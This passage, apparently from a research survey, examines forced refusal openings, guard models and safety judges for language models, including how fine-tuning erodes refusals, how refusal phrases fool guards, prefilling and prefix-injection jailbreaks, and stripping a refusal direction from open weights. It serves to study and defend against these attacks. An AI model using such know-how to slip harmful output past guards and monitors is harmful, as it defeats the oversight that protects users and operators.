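Most companies fine-tune models for ordinary work and don't want to remove their safety training. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) studied this more favorable case in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, using agents, models that carry out tasks by operating websites or running code. They trained models on harmless demonstrations, then gave them ordinary tasks and harmful ones, such as buying illegal goods or deleting a system file that stores user accounts.

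Training made the agents more capable and more dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B completed 22.4 percent of ordinary web tasks, up from 2.4 percent, and 61.9 percent of harmful ones, up from 23.8 percent. Its refusals of harmful web tasks fell from 31.8 to 7.9 percent. Part of the added harm comes from greater competence, because an agent has to be able to use a website to misuse it. On web tasks, GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B refused slightly more often after training, yet completed two to four times as many harmful tasks.

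Hahm and colleagues then started every reply of the tuned Llama agent with "I can't". The table gives the results as percentages.

| Measure | No forced words | "I can't" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful web tasks completed | 76.2 | 0 |
| Harmful code tasks completed | 63.4 | 48.1 |
| Harmful code tasks refused | 2.6 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary web tasks completed | 22.4 | 10.3 |
| Ordinary code tasks completed | 84.3 | 46.8 |

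(Some of the figures without forced words differ from those the paper gives elsewhere for what seems to be the same agent.)

On the web, the forced opening worked completely. Hahm and colleagues also report a 100 percent refusal rate, but their rule counts a reply as a refusal if it begins with a phrase such as "I can't", and the software had written that phrase itself. The drop in completed tasks is better evidence. The agent still completed nearly half of the ordinary tasks it had managed before, so the opening didn't simply break the format of its commands.

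On code tasks, the same two words prevented only about a quarter of the harmful actions. With the same underlying model, q was 0 for web tasks and 0.48 for code tasks. Harmful code tasks often look like routine work, such as copying a file, which may make it easier for the model to continue with the task after "I can't". The coding agents had also learned to respond to nearly every request by running code. So even after harmless fine-tuning, a forced refusal can't be relied on to prevent harmful actions across all tasks.

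The opening caused so many ordinary tasks to fail because the software, unlike GCD's, added it to every reply. Hahm and colleagues therefore searched for an opening that lets the model choose whether to refuse. GPT-4o proposes candidate sentences, the software tests each on a few harmful and ordinary tasks, and the best ones serve as examples for the next round. The resulting sentence for the Llama coding agent includes a promise that it "will firmly refuse any request that might be unsafe or unethical". For web agents, which write their actions as lines of code, each sentence starts with a # so that it reads as a comment.

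These openings increased refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points on the web and 44.6 points in code, while success on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.8 points in each domain. The table shows the percentages for code.

| Model | Refusals before tuning | Refusals after tuning | Refusals with added sentence | Ordinary tasks after tuning | Ordinary tasks with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
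| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.2 | 2.6 | 35.6 | 71.8 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0 | 3.1 | 29.9 | 85.5 | 82.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 13.7 | 1.5 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.1 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 19.9 | 3.2 | 69.5 | 83.9 | 79.0 |

All five models refused more often than they had before tuning, with little loss of performance. But the Llama and Qwen agents still failed to refuse about two thirds of the harmful code tasks. The last two models run on their developers' servers, so Hahm and colleagues couldn't write the start of the reply. They added the sentence to the end of the user's prompt instead.

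The position of the added sentence mattered a great deal where they could test it. The Llama agent refused 79.4 percent of harmful web tasks with a sentence at the start of its reply, and 14.3 percent with a similarly optimized one at the end of the prompt. Their probes suggest that, as in the experiments by Leong and colleagues, the tuned agent had kept the information that a task was harmful but no longer used it when it began to write. The average probe score over the whole prompt was 6.1, which still indicated harm, but the score at the last token before the reply was −4.9. Adding the opening sentence raised that second score to 2.3.

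A detector that triggers preset tokens would have had little effect on the coding agents unless it was much better than the two guard models in this study, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. With either one in front of it, the Llama agent refused only 12.2 percent of the harmful code tasks. Not every task without a refusal leads to harm. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares a search for refusal phrases with Llama Guard's verdicts on 91,090 replies to harmful prompts in its fine-tuning experiments. The two methods disagreed on 10.6 percent of the replies, and in nine out of ten of those cases Llama Guard rated the reply safe even though it contained no refusal phrase.

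### Training that protects refusals

An operator who controls the fine-tuning can try to keep the refusals intact while the model learns its new task. Qi and colleagues do this by limiting how far training can change the first few tokens. Their loss for the token at position t is

−(2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · log(π_θ / π_aligned)),

where π_θ and π_aligned are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model give to that token. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight,

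w_t = 2 / (1 + ρ^β_t), with ρ = π_θ / π_aligned.

At the start of training, ρ is 1, so the weight is 1 and the model learns normally. As the token becomes more probable than it was in the original model, the weight shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as probable as in the original model, its weight is about 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. Training can therefore change later tokens almost freely, but its effect on the first five soon weakens.

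The table shows the percentage of harmful replies after standard and constrained fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, standard | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, standard | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Chat summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
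| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The models learned their ordinary tasks almost as well as with standard training. The largest loss was in mathematics, where Llama-2's accuracy was 37.4 percent instead of 41.7 percent, while Gemma's did not fall. Strong limits on every token also kept Llama-2 safe but prevented it from learning the tasks, and weak limits on every token did not keep it safe.

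For an operator who uses preset tokens, this remedy is more likely to reduce h than q. It preserves the model's own refusal openings, which help on prompts the detector misses. On flagged prompts, the software supplies the opening anyway, and the constraint does little to limit changes to the text after it. Qi and colleagues didn't force refusals on the constrained models, so the effect on q is unknown.

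Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, protect particular words instead of particular positions. Their method, safety token regularization, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

λ · (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_k (ℓ_base − ℓ_tuned)².

Here ℓ is the logit of protected word k at position t in the original or the tuned model, T is the length of the example, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The protected words are "I", "cannot" and "can't", alone or in combination. The tests used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

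After harmful tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 62.3 percent of the time with ordinary LoRA and never with the penalty on "I" alone. Llama-3-8B's rate was 12.7 percent before tuning. After tuning, it was 47.3 percent with ordinary LoRA, 13.5 percent with the penalty on "I" and 4.0 percent with the penalty on both "I" and "cannot". When Llama-2 was tuned on the harmless Alpaca dataset with ordinary LoRA, it gave harmful replies 23.7 or 31.7 percent of the time, depending on the number of added weights. The penalty on "I" reduced these rates to 2.9 percent and zero. The penalty made each training step take about a third longer. Accuracy on commonsense questions was slightly better than with ordinary LoRA in the smallest configuration and much better in the larger ones, where ordinary LoRA became unstable.

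The reason this works so well is unclear. A word's probability depends on its logit relative to all the others, so a model could keep the logit of "I" fixed and still stop refusing if the logit of "Here" rose. Leong and colleagues found that harmful tuning raises the logits of such words by about 4, making each about 55 times as likely relative to an unchanged "I". Bach and Tran also found that protecting randomly chosen words made the model safer, for reasons they call uncertain. The penalty may work mainly by limiting how much the model changes overall. Bach and Tran also used a larger λ for data they considered risky, but an operator doesn't always know in advance which customer's data are harmful.

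SAFEHOLD, the defense in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, reinforces refusal sequences during fine-tuning. It raised the total probability of refusal openings after harmful tuning to between 0.34 and 0.77, recovering 63 to 83 percent of what the models would otherwise have lost. Training on whole refusals seems more likely than protecting only the opening to lower q, but these figures measure only how the reply begins.

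### A tuned model that checks itself

In *MetaDefense*, Jiang and Pan (2025) use the model itself to detect harmful prompts. Before customers can fine-tune the model, the provider trains it to complete the text "Is this query harmful or harmless? It is 100%" with "harmful" or "harmless". When someone sends a prompt to the fine-tuned model, the software adds this text and compares the probabilities of the two words. If "harmful" is more likely, it returns a fixed refusal message.

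Otherwise the model starts to answer, and the software asks a similar question about the partial reply at intervals. The next check comes after

k = γ · P(harmless)

tokens, where γ is typically 32. A model that is 90 percent confident writes about 29 tokens before the next check, and one that is 55 percent confident writes about 18. If a check finds the reply harmful, the software stops it and adds the refusal message.

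Jiang and Pan tested three models after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks with 10 percent harmful examples mixed in. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts to which Llama-2-7B gave a harmful reply, averaged over three tasks. Only the direct requests resembled the prompts in the safety training.

| Type of prompt | Ordinary safety training | MetaDefense | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
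| Direct request | 38.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Prefix injection | 78.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Role play | 58.9 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Refusal suppression | 60.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 |

The check on the prompt prevented more harmful replies than the checks on the reply. With the prompt check alone, the rate of harmful replies ranged from 1.4 to 7.5 percent, compared with 10.4 to 32.8 percent with only the reply checks. The prompt check missed between 0.4 and 8 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged at most 1.4 percent of ordinary ones. Answers to ordinary questions took slightly longer, at 3.67 seconds each instead of 3.62. On the two newer models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the rate of harmful replies stayed between 0.1 and 11.1 percent.

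These results show that a detector inside the model can keep working after at least some harmful tuning, which Chiniya and colleagues haven't shown for GCD. But the detector still relies on weights that the customer can change. A customer who knew about the check could try to train the model to answer it incorrectly, and the main experiments don't cover this. The separate classifier in the last column has its own weights, so fine-tuning the chat model can't change its classifications. It did slightly better than MetaDefense but used twice the memory.

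If a separate detector flags prompts and the refusal is a fixed message, r and q don't depend on the tuned weights, but fine-tuning can still raise h. At a recall of 0.727, raising h from 0.16 (the lowest value used earlier) to 0.75 would raise total harm from 4.4 to 20.5 percent, even though every flagged prompt would still get a complete and harmless refusal.

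## How forced refusals distort safety measurements

Most values of q given so far depend on an automatic judge that classifies replies as harmful or harmless. Preset refusal tokens make this classification harder because the software, rather than the model, supplies the first words of the reply. Some judges classify any reply with a refusal phrase as safe. Others evaluate the whole reply but still tend to rate harmful text as safer when it follows an apology.

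### Searching for refusal phrases

The cheapest judge is a text search that counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list, and as a successful attack otherwise. Chiniya and colleagues describe this method for GCD, and it remains common. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful when none of about 30 patterns appears. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a similar list as its main measure on about 215,000 replies because the search is instant and free.

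Suppose a detector flags 200 harmful prompts and the software begins every reply with "Sorry, I can't", which contains one of the listed phrases. In 184 cases the model completes the refusal. In the other 16, the reply becomes something like "Sorry, I can't believe nobody has explained this to you", followed by working instructions. The search finds "I can't" in all 200 replies, so the measured harm rate is 0 percent. A person who reads the continuations finds 16 harmful ones, or 8 percent.

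Phrase matching makes errors in both directions on ordinary replies. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. When a phrase matched, the reply was a refusal 93 percent of the time, but the search missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirectly worded ones. The patterns in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) agreed with human labels on 80 percent of replies and counted more refusals than people did. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0 percent of replies to XSTest prompts, and the guard model WildGuard agreed on 96.3 percent. These rates don't apply to preset tokens, because a preset phrase shows only that the detector fired and isn't evidence about the rest of the reply, as a phrase generated by the model would be.

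Counting dangerous words is no more reliable. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a keyword score that gives 30 points to a polite refusal containing "harmful", "illegal" and "address", but none to dangerous instructions that avoid the listed words.

### Scoring refusal and harm separately

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) were early to give each reply two scores. They disabled refusals in 13 chat models by removing one component of the models' internal activations, and they wanted to know what the models wrote instead. The refusal score records whether any of 12 phrases appears anywhere in the reply, and the safety score records whether the guard model Llama Guard 2 judges the reply safe.

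The refusal and safety scores can disagree. When asked for a script to break into a chemical or biological facility, Qwen-72B wrote that as an AI language model it couldn't provide one, then offered "a general outline of the steps". This reply counts as a refusal and as unsafe, and a failed preset refusal would score the same way. In the opposite case, a model asked to prove that the Earth is flat explained that it is round. That reply is safe but contains no refusal phrase.

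Mixed replies, which refuse but also contain harmful material, are fairly common under some attacks, even when nothing forces the refusal. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested guarded models with separate judges for refusal and harm, and both judges flagged 259 of 5,000 replies. When the attack disguised the request as a code-completion task, InternVL3-8B refused 34 of 100 prompts, and 13 of those refusals also contained harmful material.

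A judge needs an explicit rule for such cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) likewise counts actionable help as compliance "even if partial or caveated". Such a rule helps only if the judge still applies it when the reply opens with an apology.

### The refusal-phrase shortcut in guard models

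An operator might add a guard model to catch harmful text that follows a forced refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that the words that steer the model toward refusing can also cause the guard to miss a harmful continuation.

The problem comes from the guards' training data. In WildGuardMix, WildGuard's training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, another widely used set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". Developers often collect harmless replies from safety-trained models and harmful ones from models without such training, so these sets contain almost no replies that refuse and then help. A guard can therefore do well in training by treating a refusal phrase as a sign that the reply is harmless.

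To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues inserted a refusal sentence into 282 harmful replies from WildGuardTest and 394 from Aegis2 Test, changing nothing else. They put it before the first sentence, at the sentence break nearest the middle, or after the last sentence. The three wordings were "I cannot fulfill your request", the same refusal with an apology in front, and a friendly greeting followed by a refusal.

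The table covers seven of the nine guards on WildGuardTest and gives whole-number percentages of all harmful replies. A flip means that the guard first classified a harmful reply as harmful, but classified it as harmless after at least one of the three insertions. The last column shows how often insertions at the start caused flips after a repair described below.

| Guard model | Caught before insertion | Flipped, start | Flipped, middle | Flipped, end | Flipped, start, after repair |
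|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67 | 38 | 19 | 20 | 3 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74 | 22 | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 76 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64 | 18 | 9 | 24 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 77 | 9 | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

WildGuard did worst. Starting replies with "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" reduced the share of harmful replies it caught from 67.4 to 29.7 percent. If the 16 harmful replies in the invented example had started with that sentence, WildGuard would have caught about five, and the measured harm rate would have been 2.4 percent instead of 8. On Aegis2 Test, the insertions at the start flipped 54.8 percent of its verdicts, and those at the end flipped 59.4 percent.

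Neutral sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris" flipped less than 1 percent of WildGuard's verdicts on WildGuardTest, and at most 5.7 percent for any guard. For Qwen3Guard-8B, neutral sentences flipped 3.9 percent and refusals 6.0 percent, so much of its small weakness may have little to do with refusals. The other two guards, both from the Nemotron family, were also hardly more sensitive to refusals than to neutral text. Both were trained on versions of the Aegis2 dataset, whose developers had added 5,200 varied safe replies that explain the harm or suggest an alternative instead of just refusing.

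Harm is harder to detect behind a more complete refusal. With WildGuard, "I apologize" flipped 7.1 percent of verdicts, "I apologize, but I cannot" 16.0 percent and the full sentence 37.7 percent. Operators face a trade-off because longer openings also do more to keep the model refusing. Qi and colleagues found that base Llama gave harmful replies 14.4 percent of the time after the short apology and 2.1 percent after "I apologize, but I cannot". If WildGuard missed these replies at the rates Feng and colleagues measured, about 5.7 percent of all replies would be both harmful and undetected with the short opening, and about 1.0 percent with the longer one. This estimate favors the longer opening, but it is rough because the replies in the two studies differ.

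Five of the guards also label whether a reply is a refusal, but this label doesn't reliably expose the shortcut. When a refusal sentence flipped the verdict to harmless, Qwen3Guard-8B changed this second label to "refusal" only 18.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for WildGuard.

### Repairing the guard or removing the words

Feng and colleagues repaired the seven guards in the table without retraining them. They learned an on/off switch for each attention head and neuron, using up to 300 cases in which a refusal sentence had flipped the verdict and 150 ordinary ones. They then permanently switched off the parts that produced the flips, between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of the total. On WildGuardTest, the average flip rate for refusals at the start of a reply fell from 16.4 to 3.4 percent, and six of the seven guards caught more unaltered harmful replies than before. The flip rate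 also fell for refusals in the middle and at the end, although the examples had refusals only at the start. GuardReasoner-1B improved least.

Operators who use preset tokens can take a simpler approach and have their software remove the exact words it inserted before sending the reply to the guard. If the model completed the inserted sentence, removal leaves a fragment such as "fulfill your request", but that fragment alone didn't change any of WildGuard's verdicts. Removal doesn't help if the model adds its own second refusal before the harmful part.

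In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Olmo-3-7B-Base, a model without chat training, wrote eight replies to each of the 200 harmful XSTest prompts after a forced "I'm sorry". WildGuard classified all but 7 of the 1,600 replies as refusals and none of those 7 as harmful. The opening may have worked almost perfectly, or, if WildGuard saw the forced words, they may have led it to label some harmful replies as refusals. When Feng and colleagues tried three refusal sentences at the start of harmful replies, at least one changed WildGuard's label from compliance to refusal in 51.5 percent of cases. WildGuard was also on the panel of judges that Howard and colleagues used at high temperature.

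### General-purpose models as judges

Replacing the guard with a large general-purpose model doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 such models compare a reply with a copy that began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The two were otherwise identical, so the right answer was always a tie. They measured bias as the percentage of comparisons the version with the apology won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 and GPT-4o scored 83. Command R Plus was close to neutral at −2, while its smaller relative Command R scored −49, preferring the version without the apology.

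The effect was weaker when the judges compared replies from two different models, where adding the apology to all of one model's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Combining the votes of several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and they ranked pairs instead of grading one reply for harm, so newer judges that grade on a written scale may do better.

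Checking a judge against human labels may not reveal its bias toward apologies. In ordinary data, most apologies come with safe replies, so a judge that only detects apologies will often match those labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed best with people weren't necessarily the least affected by distractions such as apologies.

### Who deserves credit for a refusal

Even a correct count of refusals doesn't show what a safeguard contributed, because the model refuses many prompts by itself. Zhang and colleagues separated the two contributions in systems where a guard reads the prompt and either sends a fixed refusal message or passes the prompt on. They counted the guard's blocks by searching for the exact text of that message, and used a judge to count the model's own refusals among the remaining replies. The guard's share of the refusals is then

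share = blocks / (blocks + model refusals).

They tested WildGuard in front of two models that accept both text and images, with 100 prompts in each test.

| What the guard read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0 |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45 |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99 |

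A deployed guard could face either of the first two situations but never the third, because a real attacker doesn't supply the undisguised request. Researchers can create the third by accident if their software passes the guard the wrong field of a test record. Zhang and colleagues found that several published test programs make this mistake easy, though they didn't find any published results that were inflated by it.

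A guard's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. WildGuard blocked all 100 plain-text requests in front of both InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, so its share was 100 percent with each model. But harmful replies fell from 5 to 0 with InternVL3-8B and from 45 to 0 with Pixtral-12B, so the guard prevented nine times as many with Pixtral-12B.

Preset tokens need the same comparison. Suppose a detector flags 73 of 100 harmful prompts and the model would have refused 68 of those anyway. Counting refusals would attribute all 73 to the system, but forcing can prevent at most five harmful replies. The exact-match method doesn't work here because the software writes only the start of the reply. Researchers instead have to record which prompts the detector flagged and rerun the model on them without forcing.

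### A test of the guarantee

To measure the effect of preset tokens, researchers need the detector's recall (r) and three rates of harmful replies: on prompts the detector misses (h), on flagged prompts without forcing (f), and on flagged prompts with forcing (q). They should measure f and q on the same prompts, and remove the preset words before judging the replies for q. They also need the detector's false positive rate on harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

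The harmless prompts are necessary because a system that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 99 percent of harmful requests written in lookalike characters from other alphabets, but also refused 99 percent of harmless requests written the same way. In plain text, it refused 92 percent of the harmful requests and 10 percent of the harmless ones.

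The harmful prompts should include many that the model answers without a forced refusal, and some written by attackers who know the preset words and try to make them fit a harmful answer.

Each flagged prompt would then run under four conditions: no opening, "Sorry,", "Sorry, I can't", and a complete refusal sentence. With one greedy reply and ten samples at each of temperatures 1 and 2, that makes 84 replies per prompt, or 25,200 for 300 prompts. This is a modest number, since Howard and colleagues generated more than half a million replies with ordinary sampling alone. The test should run again after harmless and harmful fine-tuning, with both the detector's old thresholds and new ones.

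Removing the preset words can itself mislead a judge. "Sorry, I can't recommend mixing these chemicals" becomes "recommend mixing these chemicals", which reads like dangerous advice. People should therefore check the full text of replies that the judge rated unsafe, and of a random sample that it rated safe.

A judge can also make different errors with and without a forced opening, which would distort the difference f − q. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes this point about comparisons between attacks. Researchers can measure this effect by adding the preset words to replies known to be harmful and counting how many verdicts change. They should also report results from more than one judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight judges on identical replies and found that the choice of judge changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked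 more robust.

Suppose the 200 flagged prompts in the invented example lead to 30 harmful replies without forcing and 16 when the software forces the opening. Then f is 15 percent, q is 8 percent, and forcing prevents 7 harmful replies per 100 flagged prompts. With phrase matching, the measured q would be 0, so even if f were measured correctly, forcing would appear to prevent 15 harmful replies per 100, more than twice the actual number.

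Repeated samples add less information than their number suggests, because failures cluster on certain prompts. For N prompts with m samples each, the equivalent number of independent samples is roughly

n = N·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ),

where ρ measures how similar the outcomes for one prompt are. With 300 prompts, ten samples each and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 replies are worth about 545 independent ones. If no reply is harmful, the data can't reveal ρ, and the cautious choice is to count only the 300 prompts. The true rate could then still be as high as 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 flagged prompts without a single harmful continuation.

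## Who controls the software that generates the reply

A preset refusal is part of the program that runs a language model. That program contains the detector, the refusal opening and the instruction to insert it, while the model's weights are numbers that turn a sequence of tokens into logits. Someone who copies the weights also gets any refusals the model learned in training, which fine-tuning can erase, but not the preset refusal, which stays on the operator's server.

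Whether the forced words appear therefore depends on who can change that program or its settings. The table compares five kinds of people, on the assumption that the operator has installed a system like GCD.

| Person | Do the forced words appear on flagged prompts? | What is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted chat service | Yes | The detector, and the continuation if the prompt makes a refusal opening fit a harmful answer |
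| Developer who can set the temperature | Yes | The same, and the sampling of the continuation |
| Developer who can start the reply | It depends on how the software combines the two texts | The same as for a user, and the words next to the forced ones |
| Customer who fine-tunes a hosted model | Yes | The continuation, the model's own refusals, and the detector if it uses the tuned weights |
| Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own software | No | Everything |

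### From the chat user to the owner of the weights

A user of a hosted service controls only the prompt, so the detector is the natural target for an attack. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested a detector that averages the model's internal activations over the prompt. With full knowledge of the detector, they searched for a short text that would lower its score when added to a harmful prompt. The detector caught every harmful prompt before this text was added and none afterward. Attack success rose from 6.7 to 95.0 percent, the same rate as with no guard. A version that gives the most harmful tokens the most weight caught all the altered prompts.

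An ordinary user can't inspect the detector, so they have to guess what will get past it. An operator who runs GCD on a public model loses some of this protection, because anyone with a copy of the model can compute the same kind of gradients.

A developer who can set the temperature can't remove the forced words but can make unlikely continuations more likely. Ma and colleagues collected some reassuring evidence by having Llama-3.1-8B answer 104 direct harmful requests in their COMPLY-or-REFUSE format and sampling 12 replies to each under various temperature and truncation settings. A few samples switched to COMPLY, and about two thirds of those were harmful, but almost none of the replies after REFUSE were. However, the model generated these labels itself, so the results are weaker evidence about prompts where it would otherwise have complied.

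Sampling settings can't disable preset words, but they can disable some other software safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the company's watermark if the developer has changed the temperature, top-p or top-k.

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model also leaves the forced words in place, but the experiments on tuned models showed that those words may then do little to prevent a harmful continuation.

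Safety training is the only protection that comes with downloaded weights, and it can be weakened too. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, Falcon-Mamba-7B gave harmful replies to 10.5 percent of plain harmful requests, and to 41.5 percent after they removed the component of its activations that triggers refusal. They acknowledge that people already strip safety training from open models to redistribute "uncensored" versions, and that their method could speed this up on newer kinds of model.

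A hosted provider can also restrict a user instead of blocking a single reply, which nobody can do to a person running a model on their own computer. Since October 2026, companies that build on Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which of their customers sent each request, so that Anthropic can restrict or ban one customer without cutting off the whole company.

### When someone else starts the reply

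Prefilling is the clearest test of who controls the first token, because the operator and the developer may both want to write it. Let x be a flagged prompt, s the operator's refusal and u the developer's text. The software has four options:

| What the software does | What the model continues from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the refusal first | x, s, u | The reply opens with a refusal, but the model continues from the developer's words |
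| Puts the developer's text first | x, u, s | The refusal interrupts an answer that has already begun |
| Discards the developer's text | x, s | The forced opening works as intended |
| Rejects the request | Nothing | The model doesn't run |

Putting the refusal first literally satisfies a promise of "first-token safety", but it may achieve nothing. If the developer's text u is the start of a harmful answer, this is the situation Lyu and colleagues tested, where the refusal made no measurable difference. An operator who relies on preset tokens therefore has to discard the developer's text or reject the request.

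Anthropic now rejects prefilling, which in 2025 it still described as a "powerful technique" for controlling a reply's format or keeping a character consistent in role play. According to Laravel News, a site for web programmers, the ban applied to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Some software took time to adapt. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained in a June forum post, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, that over 70 percent of requests were failing with the error "The conversation must end with a user message."

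Anthropic extended these restrictions to small models in October, when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 and warned that code written for Haiku 4.5 could break. Requests to the new model can return an error if they include a prefill or set temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic had already removed those three settings from the main functions of its Python library in August. A developer using Haiku 5.5 therefore has little more control over the wording of a reply than a chat user does.

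The note on Haiku 5.5 gives no reason for these changes. Anthropic probably decided to reject prefills partly because of reasoning, which it calls extended thinking. Prefilling never worked with extended thinking, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that developers can't turn thinking off on that model. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had already been rejecting prefills for months when it released Opus 5 in July, and developers could still turn thinking off on that model except at the highest effort settings. Anthropic may also have wanted to close a known jailbreak route, which Qi and colleagues used on Llama-2.

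Programs that use a hosted model usually send the whole conversation with every request, including the model's earlier replies, so a developer can still alter what the model appears to have said. Anthropic checks for such edits on some newer Claude models. With Claude Fable 5.2, it returns an error if the developer edits the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. According to Anthropic, the request goes through if the developer leaves that reasoning out, so the check doesn't guarantee that the model wrote every earlier reply.

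The ban on prefills also prevents developers from using preset refusal tokens for safety. A developer building on Opus 5.5 can't force the model to begin with "Sorry, I can't", and can't compute GCD's gradients without the model's weights. Only Anthropic could run such a system on Claude. A developer can still put a separate detector in front of the model and send a fixed refusal message, which requires no access to the model.

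Anthropic has offered business customers a version of this since August. They can connect a security server that receives each prompt from their staff and allows or denies it before the model runs. A customer could run GCD's detector on that server, using a copy of an open model. This would produce a fixed block instead of forcing the opening of the model's reply.

### A guard that acts inside the model

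An operator who has the weights can also alter the model's calculations. Bosco and Srinivasan did this with a gate that strengthens the model's tendency to refuse throughout the reply. They worked mainly with Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state, whereas transformers compare tokens through attention.

Their detector is a linear probe that reads the prompt once. If it estimates the probability of harm at more than 0.5, the software adds a fixed vector to the output of eight of the model's layers at every token:

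y_t ← y_t + α·û, with û = (μ_harm − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harm − μ_benign‖.

Here y_t is a layer's output at token t, μ_harm and μ_benign are the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and α sets the strength. The adjustment continues for the whole reply, but the model still chooses every word. Software that uses preset tokens stops intervening after the opening. The gate is also part of the serving software, so neither it nor the adjustment applies when someone runs the original weights elsewhere.

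The gate's best result was against prefix injection, a jailbreak that usually asks the model to start its reply with an agreeable phrase. The gate reduced attack success from 98.2 to 3.3 percent over three runs totaling 600 prompts. The attacker in this study controls only the prompt, so the result doesn't show how the gate would handle a reply whose opening was written by someone other than the model.

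The table gives results from the main test on Falcon-Mamba, with 200 prompts per attack, and from a repeat with longer replies. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Attack success, no guard | With gate, 64 tokens | With gate, 256 tokens | Coherent replies, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 98.0 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| Role play | 81.5 | 30.0 | 55.0 | 23.5 |
| Fictional framing | 87.0 | 16.5 | – | – |

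The gate works only for short replies. At 256 tokens, most of the text was incoherent, and none of the strengths Bosco and Srinivasan tried blocked the attacks while keeping the text readable. Sixty-four tokens is about two or three sentences, much shorter than a typical chatbot reply.

The role-play result also helps show whether a reply that opens with a refusal stays a refusal. With the gate on, 169 of 200 replies began with a refusal disclaimer, compared with 13 before, but the judge still rated 60 of the 200 (30 percent) harmful. Since 31 replies lacked a disclaimer, at least 29 of the harmful replies must have opened with one, if both counts cover the same replies. That is at least 17 percent of the replies with a disclaimer, even though the gate kept pushing toward refusal at every token. On the transformer Mistral-7B, the gate made role play more effective, raising attack success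 from 63.5 to 78.0 percent.

Bosco and Srinivasan compared the gate with a fixed refusal message triggered by the same detector. Neither let any attack through in this test, which counted refusals by searching for phrases. The model alone refused 32.5 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 46.3 percent with the gate and 47.5 percent with the fixed message. They conclude that the gate adds no protection of its own, and present the gate as evidence about where refusal can be read inside different kinds of model. For an operator, the fixed message is the better choice because it works equally well for replies of any length.

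### Models that reason before they answer

For a model that reasons first, "the first token of the reply" could mean the first token of the reasoning or of the answer.

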